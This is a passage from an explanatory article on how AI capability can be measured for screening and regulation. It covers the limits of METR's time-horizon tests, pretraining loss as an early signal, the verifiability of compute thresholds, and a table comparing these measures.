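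METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the doubling time itself could be wrong.

The tests can also lack tasks hard enough for the strongest models. Lee explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't to bracket its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the interval around its horizon was very wide. METR has since added longer tasks, but the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update still describes capabilities as "harder to measure". Horizons may also overstate what models can do in real research, as OpenAI's internal data suggested.

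Direct measures of capability are best suited to ranking, because the models already exist, but they come late for screening. In November 2026, Anthropic was using its strongest model internally and had not released it, so outsiders could test it only by invitation. A developer can estimate the loss of a planned training run from smaller runs and can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so loss is available weeks or months before a test of the finished model.

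### The measures compared

Raw compute is still the only one of these measures that outsiders can partly check without the developer's help, using chips, electricity and time. International agreements to slow AI development would depend on such checks. backslashN calls Anthropic's low FLOP figures very bad news for these plans. One plan would let developers share new methods freely because inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to use them. Nesov replies that the effect on such plans depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in which case a copy would still need 10²⁶ FLOP after a threefold gain in efficiency.

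Anthropic wants to keep compute as a first filter. Since June 2026 it has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to 机器之心.

| Measure | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Comparable across developers? | Covers post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute | Yes, from the plan for the run | Partly, from chips and running time | Yes, if they count the same way | Counts the operations, but not how much they help |
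| Effective compute | Roughly, by the developer | No, because efficiency gains are private | Only with an agreed reference method | Only if the efficiency estimate includes it |
| Development compute | Only as a budget | Partly, where companies publish spending | Roughly, since prices and chip use differ | Yes, along with experiments |
| Pretraining loss | The developer can predict it | Only with access to the pre-trained model | Only on the same text, adjusted for tokens | No |
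| Direct measures (ECI, time horizon) | No | Yes, once they can use the model | Yes, with the same tests, tools and thinking time | Yes |
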